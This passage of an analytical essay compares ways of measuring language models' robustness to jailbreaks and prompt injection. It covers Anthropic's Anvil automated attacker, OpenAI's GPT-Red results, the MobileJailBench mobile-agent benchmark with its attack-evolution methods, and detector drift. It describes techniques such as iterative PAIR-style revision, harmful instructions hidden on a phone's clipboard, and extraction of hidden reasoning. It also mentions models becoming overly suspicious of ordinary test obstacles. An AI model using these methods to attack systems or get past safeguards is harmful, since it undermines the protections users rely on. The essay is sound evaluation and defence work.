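| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

If OpenAI used the same tests both times, Sol became slightly more robust, while Luna became more vulnerable to indirect injections. But a change in the attacker or the scenarios could also explain differences this small. OpenAI attributes the results to its GPT-Red method, which could mean the July attacker or a newer version. A 0.01% failure rate against the July attacker would be as ambiguous as the earlier 0.05%, but it would be much stronger evidence of general robustness if the attacker had recently trained on GPT-6 Sol.

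The GPT-6 models also did better in one of the areas where GPT-Red had less training. In tests of jailbreaks spread over several messages, both models resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol at every query budget OpenAI tried.

Bao reports OpenAI's observation that its models have become better at recognising tests, and that they sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. OpenAI raises this because it makes those tests a less reliable guide to real use, but it could also mean that training against injections has made the models too suspicious. Testing them on harmless files and emails that contain instructions would show how often they make this mistake in ordinary work.

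## Anvil: replayed attacks, adaptive attacks and real traffic compared

Anthropic announced its own automated attacker, Anvil, in November 2026. Anvil relies mainly on the general abilities of an existing Claude model, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-Red specifically to attack. A Chinese news article, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), describes how Anvil works. It starts many independent Claude sessions in parallel. Each one sends a request to the target, reads the response and revises its next request, much as PAIR does. Researchers can also give the sessions strategies to start from.

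The target is usually a Claude model protected by a classifier, a separate model that monitors the conversation and blocks forbidden content. In a recent Anthropic design, the classifier reads each reply together with the request that led to it. An attack succeeds only if the target produces the forbidden content and the classifier does not block it.

### Comparison with human testers

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders who report ways past Anthropic's safeguards. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of past goals from its safety roadmap, records that the company met this goal on October 6. The archive doesn't name the system used, but the results match those that 智东西 gives for Anvil.

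The comparison covered bounties on Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. It used the same eight questions on three generations of classifier, for 24 pairings. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

The 24 pairings are weaker evidence than 24 independent tests, because each question appears three times and an attack that beats one classifier may help against the next. The result also depends on how Anthropic grades severity, and Anthropic notes in a proposal about cybersecurity safeguards that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

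On some questions, Anvil was compared with weak human results. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. The difference in time is also hard to interpret because Anvil runs many sessions at once. But Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when compared at the same number of requests, so speed alone doesn't explain its lead.

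People did try a wider range of approaches than Anvil. Claude sorted sampled attacks into 54 strategies: 30 used by both, 18 used only by people and six used only by Anvil. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The six that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. A developer who relied on Anvil alone would miss a third of the known strategies, though mostly weaker ones.

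### Three measures of one safeguard

The most useful results for comparing test methods come from another classifier, which stops users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning (the text it produces while working out an answer). Researchers gave the target tasks in mathematics, science and programming, graded how completely it revealed its reasoning, and counted a leak as substantial if the grade passed a fixed threshold.

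As Anthropic revised this classifier, it measured the effect in three ways. It replayed stored attacks and counted how many the classifier missed. It ran Anvil and counted how many requests it took for half the sessions to get a substantial leak. It also measured how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded in real traffic, the requests that customers send to its models. 智东西 gives these results:

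| Measure | Model | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks missed | not given | 31.5% | 0.4% | 79-fold fall |
| Requests for half of Anvil's sessions to succeed | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4-fold rise |
| Requests for half of Anvil's sessions to succeed | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0-fold rise |
| Success in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% | 2.3-fold fall |
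| Success in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% | fall to zero |

Judging by replay alone, Anthropic had almost solved the problem. Anvil still succeeded in half its sessions, but at about three times the cost.

### Why replay improved so much more

A new version of the classifier could do well on the stored attacks by recognising them, as with any fixed attack set. But Anvil could change its requests in response to each version.

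Suppose the bakery adds a filter that blocks 99 of 100 prompts that used to get its assistant to name a rival. An attacker who writes new prompts might still get a name, but need thirty messages instead of ten.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the replay results could be as a guide to cost. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success is

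n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p).

n is about 1.8 when p is 31.5% and about 173 when p is 0.4%. Anvil's cost rose about threefold, but someone with only the replay results might infer from these values of n that attacks had become more than 90 times as expensive.

Only the increases are comparable, because the attempts are counted differently. Anvil's count includes the requests that failed during its search for an attack, while a stored attack comes from a search that was already finished.

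### Queries needed as a measure of robustness

Most tests fix the query budget and report the attack success rate. Anthropic's adaptive measure instead fixes the success rate at 50% and reports the number of queries needed to reach it. This helps when an attacker nearly always succeeds eventually. In a cybersecurity test, for example, Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations of task and model, but the time to the first success ranged from half an hour to three and a half hours.

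Stopping at half the sessions also avoids a problem with averages. A session that never succeeds has no final query count, so a tester computing an average would have to leave it out or invent a number. The halfway point doesn't depend on how long the slowest sessions would have taken.

The drawback is that it also gives little information about the fastest sessions, which matter most if a single leak is enough to cause harm. In a separate comparison with human experts on hidden reasoning, Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while the experts needed about 102,200. A first success depends partly on luck, so the ratio of 235 is not very reliable. By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks, which is better evidence of its efficiency. The worst leaks obtained by Anvil and by the experts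 were about equally severe.

The number of queries also depends on how hard the task is. In its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic separated this from the effect of the safeguards by running Anvil with the safeguards on and off. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them, and the largest increase was 28-fold. A tester who had only the figure with safeguards on could mistake a difficult task for a strong defence.

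智东西 doesn't specify whether the 9,003 requests for Opus 5.5 are the total for all sessions or the count for a typical one, so the change between versions is easier to interpret than the number itself. A threefold rise in requests may also protect a model more than it appears to, because extra requests raise the risk of detection.

### The library of 79 pairings

Running Anvil from the beginning on each new version of the classifier took about a day. Anthropic therefore built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Testing with this library took three hours and ranked the versions in the same order as the full run. The query counts for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 come from this method.

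Like the WildTeaming library, this one stores strategies instead of finished prompts, so Claude still writes and revises the requests but doesn't have to find a promising approach first. A developer can run about eight such tests in a day, enough to compare several drafts of a classifier before choosing one.

The library can preserve the ranking and still measure the differences inaccurately. Suppose a full search needs 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 requests against three versions, and the library needs 500, 600 and 6,000. Both put the versions in the same order, but the third looks ten times as robust as the second with the library and only one and a half times as robust with the full search.

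The library can also go out of date. Anthropic uses Anvil's findings to improve the classifier, so later versions may become especially good at blocking the strategies in the library. The number of requests would then rise even if a fresh search could find another strategy as quickly as before. This could have inflated the threefold increase, and a full search against the earliest and latest versions would show by how much. The tester could add any new strategies from that search to the library, but would then have to retest the older versions to keep the results comparable.

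### What real traffic adds

Real traffic is a useful check because the attacks in it don't come from Anvil. If the classifier had learned to resist only Anvil's attacks, the success rate of attacks in real traffic would probably have changed little. That rate fell on both models for which 智东西 gives figures, which is evidence that the improvement extends beyond Anvil.

The evidence is limited because Anthropic made several other improvements to its safeguards during the same period. Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole fall to Anvil, and reports only that success in real traffic fell as the results in Anvil's tests improved. The people making the attempts may also have changed. If the most skilled attackers gave up or moved to another model, the success rate would fall even if the classifier stayed the same. Anthropic can also count only the attempts it recognises, and the ones it misses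 may succeed more often.

The 0% for Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If none of 50 independent attempts succeeded, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate would still be almost 6%. With 1,000 attempts, the limit would be 0.3%.

Fable 5.1 is the only model with figures for both adaptive attacks and real traffic. Its 0% success rate in real traffic is consistent with Anvil's results, since few people are likely to send thousands of carefully revised requests. The traffic figure reflects the attackers Anthropic faced at the time, so Anvil's figure is a better guide to what a persistent, well-equipped attacker could do.

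The two measures might rank models differently. Fable 5.1 had a lower attack success rate in real traffic than Opus 5, but Anvil needed less than half as many requests against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5.5. These figures don't establish a difference in ranking because they cover different Opus models. Traffic results for Opus 5.5 or Anvil results for Opus 5 would allow a direct comparison.

### A stronger attacker changes the scale

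Anthropic found that Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model, which matches the direction of the capability-gap curve. Anthropic can therefore keep Anvil up to date fairly easily by giving it a newer Claude model, without training a special attacker. But each upgrade also changes how strong an attack a given number of queries represents.

Suppose a newer Claude model, used as the attacker, needs only half as many requests, so that the count for the latest classifier on Opus 5.5 drops from 9,003 to about 4,500. Someone who compared this with the original 2,631 would conclude that beating the latest classifier takes 1.7 times as many requests as beating the old one, when the increase with the same attacker was 3.4-fold. Running the new attacker against the old classifier as well would prevent this mistake.

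The tools around the model also affect how well an attacker performs. Anthropic's previous automated attacker lacked Anvil's tools for probing a classifier's scores and exploring complex strategies. With similar budgets, it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118.

Outsiders would struggle to run the same test with an ordinary Claude model. When Anthropic left the attacker model's safeguards on, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, mostly at the first request. Anvil's query counts therefore apply to an attacker with a strong model that has no such safeguards.

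### Harmless requests

None of the three measures shows whether the classifier blocks many harmless requests, as PIGuard did. An experiment inspired by Anvil shows why this needs a separate test. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol retrain a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that had lost most of its refusals. GPT-6.1 Sol could test its changes repeatedly on one set of questions, while a second set remained unused until the end.

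On the second set, judgments that Gemma had given harmful help fell from 470 out of 663 to one. Judgments that it had refused a harmless request rose from none to 25 out of 348, or 7.2%. Skye and Eam had set a limit of five percentage points on that increase. The retrained model had met the limit on the questions used during development but exceeded it on the new ones.

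## MobileJailBench and other test sets that are renewed

When Anthropic adds strategies to Anvil's library, it can keep the results comparable by retesting older versions of its own classifier. Publishers of a public benchmark that covers many developers' models often can't retest the older ones, because commercial models go out of service. They have to replace tasks that are no longer informative and still be able to tell whether newer models are safer.

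*MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark meant to change in this way. It targets mobile agents, which operate a phone by reading the screen and tapping on it as a person would.

### A simulated phone

MobileJailBench has 520 tasks on a simulated phone with 28 apps, including messaging, finance and a calendar. Some tasks are ordinary and check that an agent can use the phone. Others ask for something harmful, such as leaking private data. Explicit tasks state the harmful request openly. Implicit tasks give a harmless-looking instruction and put the harmful part where the agent will come across it, such as on the phone's clipboard. Composite tasks combine ordinary and harmful work.

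A program checks whether an attack succeeded by comparing the phone's state before and after. If the goal is to send a contact list to a stranger, the attack succeeds only if the phone has sent it. If the agent agrees to help but can't find its way through the menus, the attack counts as a failure.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, each in two agent programs. On average, agents refused 26.8% of explicit tasks but only 6.6% of implicit ones. They took at least one step towards the harmful goal in 68.9% of explicit tasks and 86.6% of implicit ones. The drop in refusals did not show up in the attack success rate, which was slightly lower on implicit tasks (56.4% compared with 59.8%) because agents more often started the harmful work without finishing it.

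### Stronger attacks on old tasks, and new tasks

The first way to renew the test is Failure-Distilled Jailbreak Evolution (FDJE), which keeps the tasks and strengthens the attacks. It runs each task once as written and sets aside those that succeed, so that the rest of the query budget goes to those that failed. If the agent refused, FDJE places the request among ordinary chores. If the agent tried but couldn't finish, FDJE adds directions for navigating the phone.

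Tasks that remain after this step move to an implicit form. An attacker model then revises the wording that introduces the instruction, using a summary of the latest failure, and the program keeps a revision only if it brought the agent closer to the goal. The search ends when the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The harmful outcome and the check for it stay the same, so a success after many revisions still counts for the original task.

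The second way, Weakness-Driven Benchmark Expansion (WDBE), writes new tasks. An agent studies a record of how a target failed, works out the weakness behind the failure, and drafts a task that tests it in a different workflow. The draft has to pass four reviews:

- the phone's apps and files must make the task possible;
- the outcome must still be harmful after removing any alarming labels;
- the task must contain concrete made-up data instead of placeholders;
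- there must be a clear victim and a plausible way for the victim to lose something.

A program then builds the task and tests its success check, which must return 0 for the untouched phone and 1 for a phone where the harm has been done. Before the task joins the benchmark, a recorded run must also show that an agent can reach the harmful outcome through the screen. This guards against impossible tasks, which every model would appear to resist.

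Each release has a fixed list of tasks, and new tasks are added only in the next release. Two models tested on the same release therefore face the same goals, even though FDJE may attack them differently.

### Results on ten models

The table gives the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded. Attacks in the first and last columns had two tries per task, while FDJE had a larger budget. The last column covers 50 tasks written by WDBE.

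| Model | Original tasks, two tries | Original tasks, FDJE | New tasks, two tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.3% | 98.6% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.4% | 97.1% | 90% |
| GLM-4.6V | 83.6% | 95.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.4% | 94.3% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.0% | 87.9% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 88.6% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 63.6% | 64% |
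| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 70.0% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.6% | 56% |
| Average | 69.6% | 85.9% | 76% |

FDJE raised the average by 16 percentage points, but some of the gain comes from extra tries, and the two-try baseline can't separate their effect from that of better attacks. The gains also varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked the most robust on the original tasks, but three models did better than it under FDJE. It had completed only 49% of ordinary tasks and seldom refused harmful ones, so its good original score was probably due largely to difficulty using the phone, and directions for navigating the phone would have helped the attacks succeed. Kimi K3 also struggled with ordinary tasks, but it refused about half of the explicit harmful ones, and its rate rose by less than four points.

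In an ablation that varied where an implicit task hides the harmful part, attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time when the hiding place matched the instruction and 87.1% when it didn't. In a comparison of attack methods on Qwen3.5-122B, FDJE succeeded in 100% of attempts and a tree search in 94.3%. This target is so weak that one method has little room to do better than another. When the agent's prompt included a safety warning, attacks still succeeded 57.9% of the time.

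### A common judging procedure

The state of the phone shows whether the harm happened, but not whether the agent recognised the danger. To assess that, Wang and colleagues use a judge model that reads the record of a run twice, the second time without seeing its first verdict. The model must support each verdict with exact quotations from the record, and a program discards any verdict that contains an invented quotation. If two valid verdicts conflict, they use a further check to try to settle the matter. If neither verdict is valid, the run stays unscored.

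This procedure agreed with the reference labels 97.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a single reading by a judge model. The difference was larger on the question of whether the agent had openly taken up the harmful goal. On a set of hard cases, the full procedure matched the true rate of 83.3%, while a single judge gave 63.3% and a vote among three judgments gave 62.3%. Voting cancels out random mistakes but not ones that the judge makes every time.

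As with replays, the judge has to stay the same from one release to the next.

### Linking an old set to a new one

Suppose a developer releases models A, B and C in that order. A tester uses an old set of attacks on A and B, then replaces it with a harder set and uses that on B and C. The percentages are failure rates, so lower is better.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old set | 20% | 5% | not tested |
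| New set | not tested | 30% | 15% |
| Linked index | 100 | 25 | 12.5 |

C failed half as often as B on the same attacks. But a plot of each model's result at its release would show 20, 5 and 15, and a reader might conclude that C is less safe than B. The rise from 5 to 15 comes from the harder set.

Linking removes this effect by comparing A and C through B, which was tested on both sets. B failed a quarter as often as A on the old set, so if A's index is 100, B's is 25. C failed half as often as B on the new set, so C's index is 12.5. This amounts to estimating that C would have failed 2.5% of the old attacks.

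The estimate assumes that C would also fail half as often as B on the old set, which may be wrong. If the old set contains jailbreaks and the new one contains prompt injections, C could resist injections better than B without resisting jailbreaks any better. The index would then combine progress on two different problems into one misleading number.

The bridge model's result can also be unrepresentative. If the tester wrote the new attacks by studying B's failures, B's 30% would be unusually high for a model of its quality. On attacks written without reference to B, B and C might both fail 15% of the time, and C's index would be 25, showing no improvement over B.

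Small numbers of failures also make the index imprecise. If the old set had 100 attacks, B failed on five, and the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 2% to 11%. That uncertainty alone would put C's index between about 5 and 28. If B had failed on none of them, the tester couldn't calculate a link. Each later replacement adds another uncertain link to the chain.

The index also depends on the scale chosen. Comparing odds (failures to resist divided by successes) instead of percentages gives index values of 100, 21 and 9 for the same results.

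### A check with real results

Wang and colleagues tested all ten models on both the original and the new tasks, so their results show how well linking would have worked. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 66% attack success rate on the new tasks, and we can suppose that nobody had tested it on the original ones.

With GPT-5.5 as the bridge, the estimate for the original tasks would be 66 × 56.4 ÷ 74, or about 50%. With GLM-4.6V, it would be about 73%. The real figure was 62.9%. The combined results of the other nine models give a much closer estimate of 60%.

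GPT-5.5 and GLM-4.6V are probably poor choices for comparing results between an old test set and its replacement, for opposite reasons. GPT-5.5 refused 60% of the explicit tasks but only 5.7% of the implicit ones, so its refusals depend heavily on the request being obviously harmful. They would fall especially sharply if the new tasks hid the harm better. GLM-4.6V refused nothing in either group, so its refusal rate couldn't fall. A tester who has to replace a set should therefore run several models on both versions, including some that refuse often and some that don't.

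The two sets were fairly easy to link because the same team wrote both for the same simulated phone and ran them on the same models. Sets built years apart by different people would be harder to link.

### Tests fitted to one model

WDBE generates tasks from observed weaknesses, and tasks drawn mainly from one model's failures would be an unfair basis for ranking it against others. The 50 new tasks appear to come mainly from failures by Qwen3.5-122B, since Wang and colleagues present the nine other models' results as evidence that the tasks transfer. On a single try, attacks succeeded on 96% of these tasks against Qwen3.5-122B and on 36% to 82% against the others.

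The damage seems limited here. Qwen3.5-122B was already the easiest target on the original tasks, and its two-try rate rose by 6.7 percentage points between the two sets, about the same as the average rise of 6.4 for the other nine. But its rate could not have risen by more than 10.7 points, so a stronger bias might not show up in these figures.

A tester can reduce the problem by writing the same number of tasks from each model's failures. Suppose models A and B are equally robust, and each fails on 90% of tasks written from its own failures and 40% of those written from the other's. With only the tasks written from A's failures, A would look more than twice as vulnerable as B. With equal numbers from both, each would fail 65% of the time. The tester could also score each model only on tasks written from the other's failures, which gives 40% for both.

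Dziemian and colleagues did something similar when they turned their prompt-injection contest into a benchmark. The contest produced 8,648 successful attacks, far more against some models than others. They kept at most nine for each model and scenario pair, for a total of 2,679. The limit keeps attacks on the weakest models from making up most of the set, but it can't add attacks where nobody succeeded, so the set still has fewer attacks on the most robust models. The benchmark may therefore reveal less about those models' particular weaknesses.

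How much this matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to repair Qwen3.5-122B needs tests aimed at its weaknesses, even if they are unfair to other models. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that an open-ended search for failures changes what it samples as it goes, so it can't show how common failures are. The 96% success rate on the new tasks therefore doesn't estimate how often people could misuse a phone agent in practice.

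### Price indexes, anchors and hidden items

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index. Statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods and update the basket as people's purchases change. Benchmark developers would likewise update the tasks as software, attacks and defences change. Statisticians have to link the old basket to the new one, typically by pricing both for the same period, much as a tester runs model B on both test sets.

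Including bread in a price index doesn't lower its price, but a model's failure rate on a known test may fall because its developer trained on that test. Choosing which attacks to include is also harder than choosing goods for a price index, because household surveys show what people buy, while the best record of the attacks people attempt is private traffic held by the developers.

To keep results comparable, the paper suggests combining a stable set of tasks with a live set drawn from newly disclosed vulnerabilities and current competitions. Testing against real systems in use would be even more up to date, but it could damage them, and nobody could repeat the test under the same conditions. Having AI agents write the tasks would be cheaper than paying experts, but an agent that shares blind spots with the model it is testing may never write tasks that expose them. The paper recommends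 using a variety of models and training data to limit this risk.

*EvalSafetyGap* proposes a similar mixture, with stable anchors, hidden items that the publisher regularly refreshes, dated releases, and occasional human checks. Anchors stay in every release so that testers can compare models over time, but they are also the items most likely to leak. If a new model does much better on the anchors but no better on fresh items of similar difficulty, its developer may have trained on the anchors, and the apparent progress is doubtful.

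Hidden test items leak more slowly, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair or correctly scored. Publishing them after a release makes those checks possible but shortens the items' useful life. Even unpublished items aren't completely secret, because testers normally have to send them to a commercial model developer's servers. Replacing items also costs money, and the publisher must keep the same rules for writing them and measuring their difficulty, or the new items won't be comparable with the old ones.

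Dated releases take the least effort of these measures. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index built from four public tests and one of the company's own. The company keeps the launch results on a fixed page and puts later ones on a separate live leaderboard. It plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks in later versions, so readers will need to check which version a score belongs to.

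### Gray Swan's contests and private tests

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses several of these ideas. In early December 2026 it covered 17 benchmarks and had reports on 78 models. The firm keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it gets new attacks from public contests. It has run 19 contests since September 2024, on 147 models. The tracker's charts show measurement dates, and its prompt-injection benchmark is now labelled version 2.0.

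The contests supply attacks that people adapted to recent models. In the contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026, attacks succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest target, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Once added to a benchmark, however, these attacks are fixed like any others. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on an earlier Gray Swan contest, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models. A test set therefore needs attacks developed against many models, and regular additions as new models appear. Dziemian and colleagues planned to renew their benchmark every quarter.

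They published the test software and 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which had worked on a closed model, and kept most of the others private. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models, and government institutes in the US and UK received everything. Sharing attacks helps developers fix faults, but because the benchmark draws on the same pool, it becomes a weaker test of their next models.

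Contest results are harder to compare over time than benchmark scores, because the attackers change along with the models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first contest in 2024 was mostly about chatbots, and that clever participants could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. Attacking today's agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A lower success rate could therefore mean that the models are stronger or that the attackers are weaker. Including the same older model in every contest would help show which.

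Renewing a test set through a contest is also expensive. The October 2026 contest released new scenarios every week and offered $300,000 in prizes. The money came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, all of which develop models.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Detectors, the programs that screen prompts for attacks, also learn from past examples and have to keep up with new ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly detectors become outdated. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

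They then retrained the detector every week. To avoid paying people to label new prompts, they had the current detector label each week's prompts and trained the next version on those labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% on harmless prompts, the miss rate over the whole period was 0.3%, compared with about 4% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining on labels from people also gave a miss rate of 0.3%.

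This worked only when the first detector was good and updates were frequent. Results were much worse when the first detector had only one week of human-labelled examples. The table shows miss rates at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Without any retraining, the miss rate was 4.5%.

| Retraining | Detector's own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Every month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
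| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

A detector retrained every two months on its own labels was no better than one that was never retrained. By the time it labelled the new prompts, too many of them had changed too much for it to recognise, so it was trained on its own labelling errors.

The weekly retrained detector did worse on sudden changes. Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automated attack that were not in the data, GCG and AutoDAN. Among prompts that had drawn a harmful answer, the detector caught only 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. A second method caught 79% and 51%. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers them, so it doesn't rely on familiar wording. This method was less accurate on the ordinary jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to find new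 kinds of attack that people can then add to the detector's training data.

The exact speed of decline is uncertain, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 texts on a sharing website. The researchers used the votes each text received to simulate when people would have used it. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it. Attackers who tried to get around it could make it go out of date much faster.
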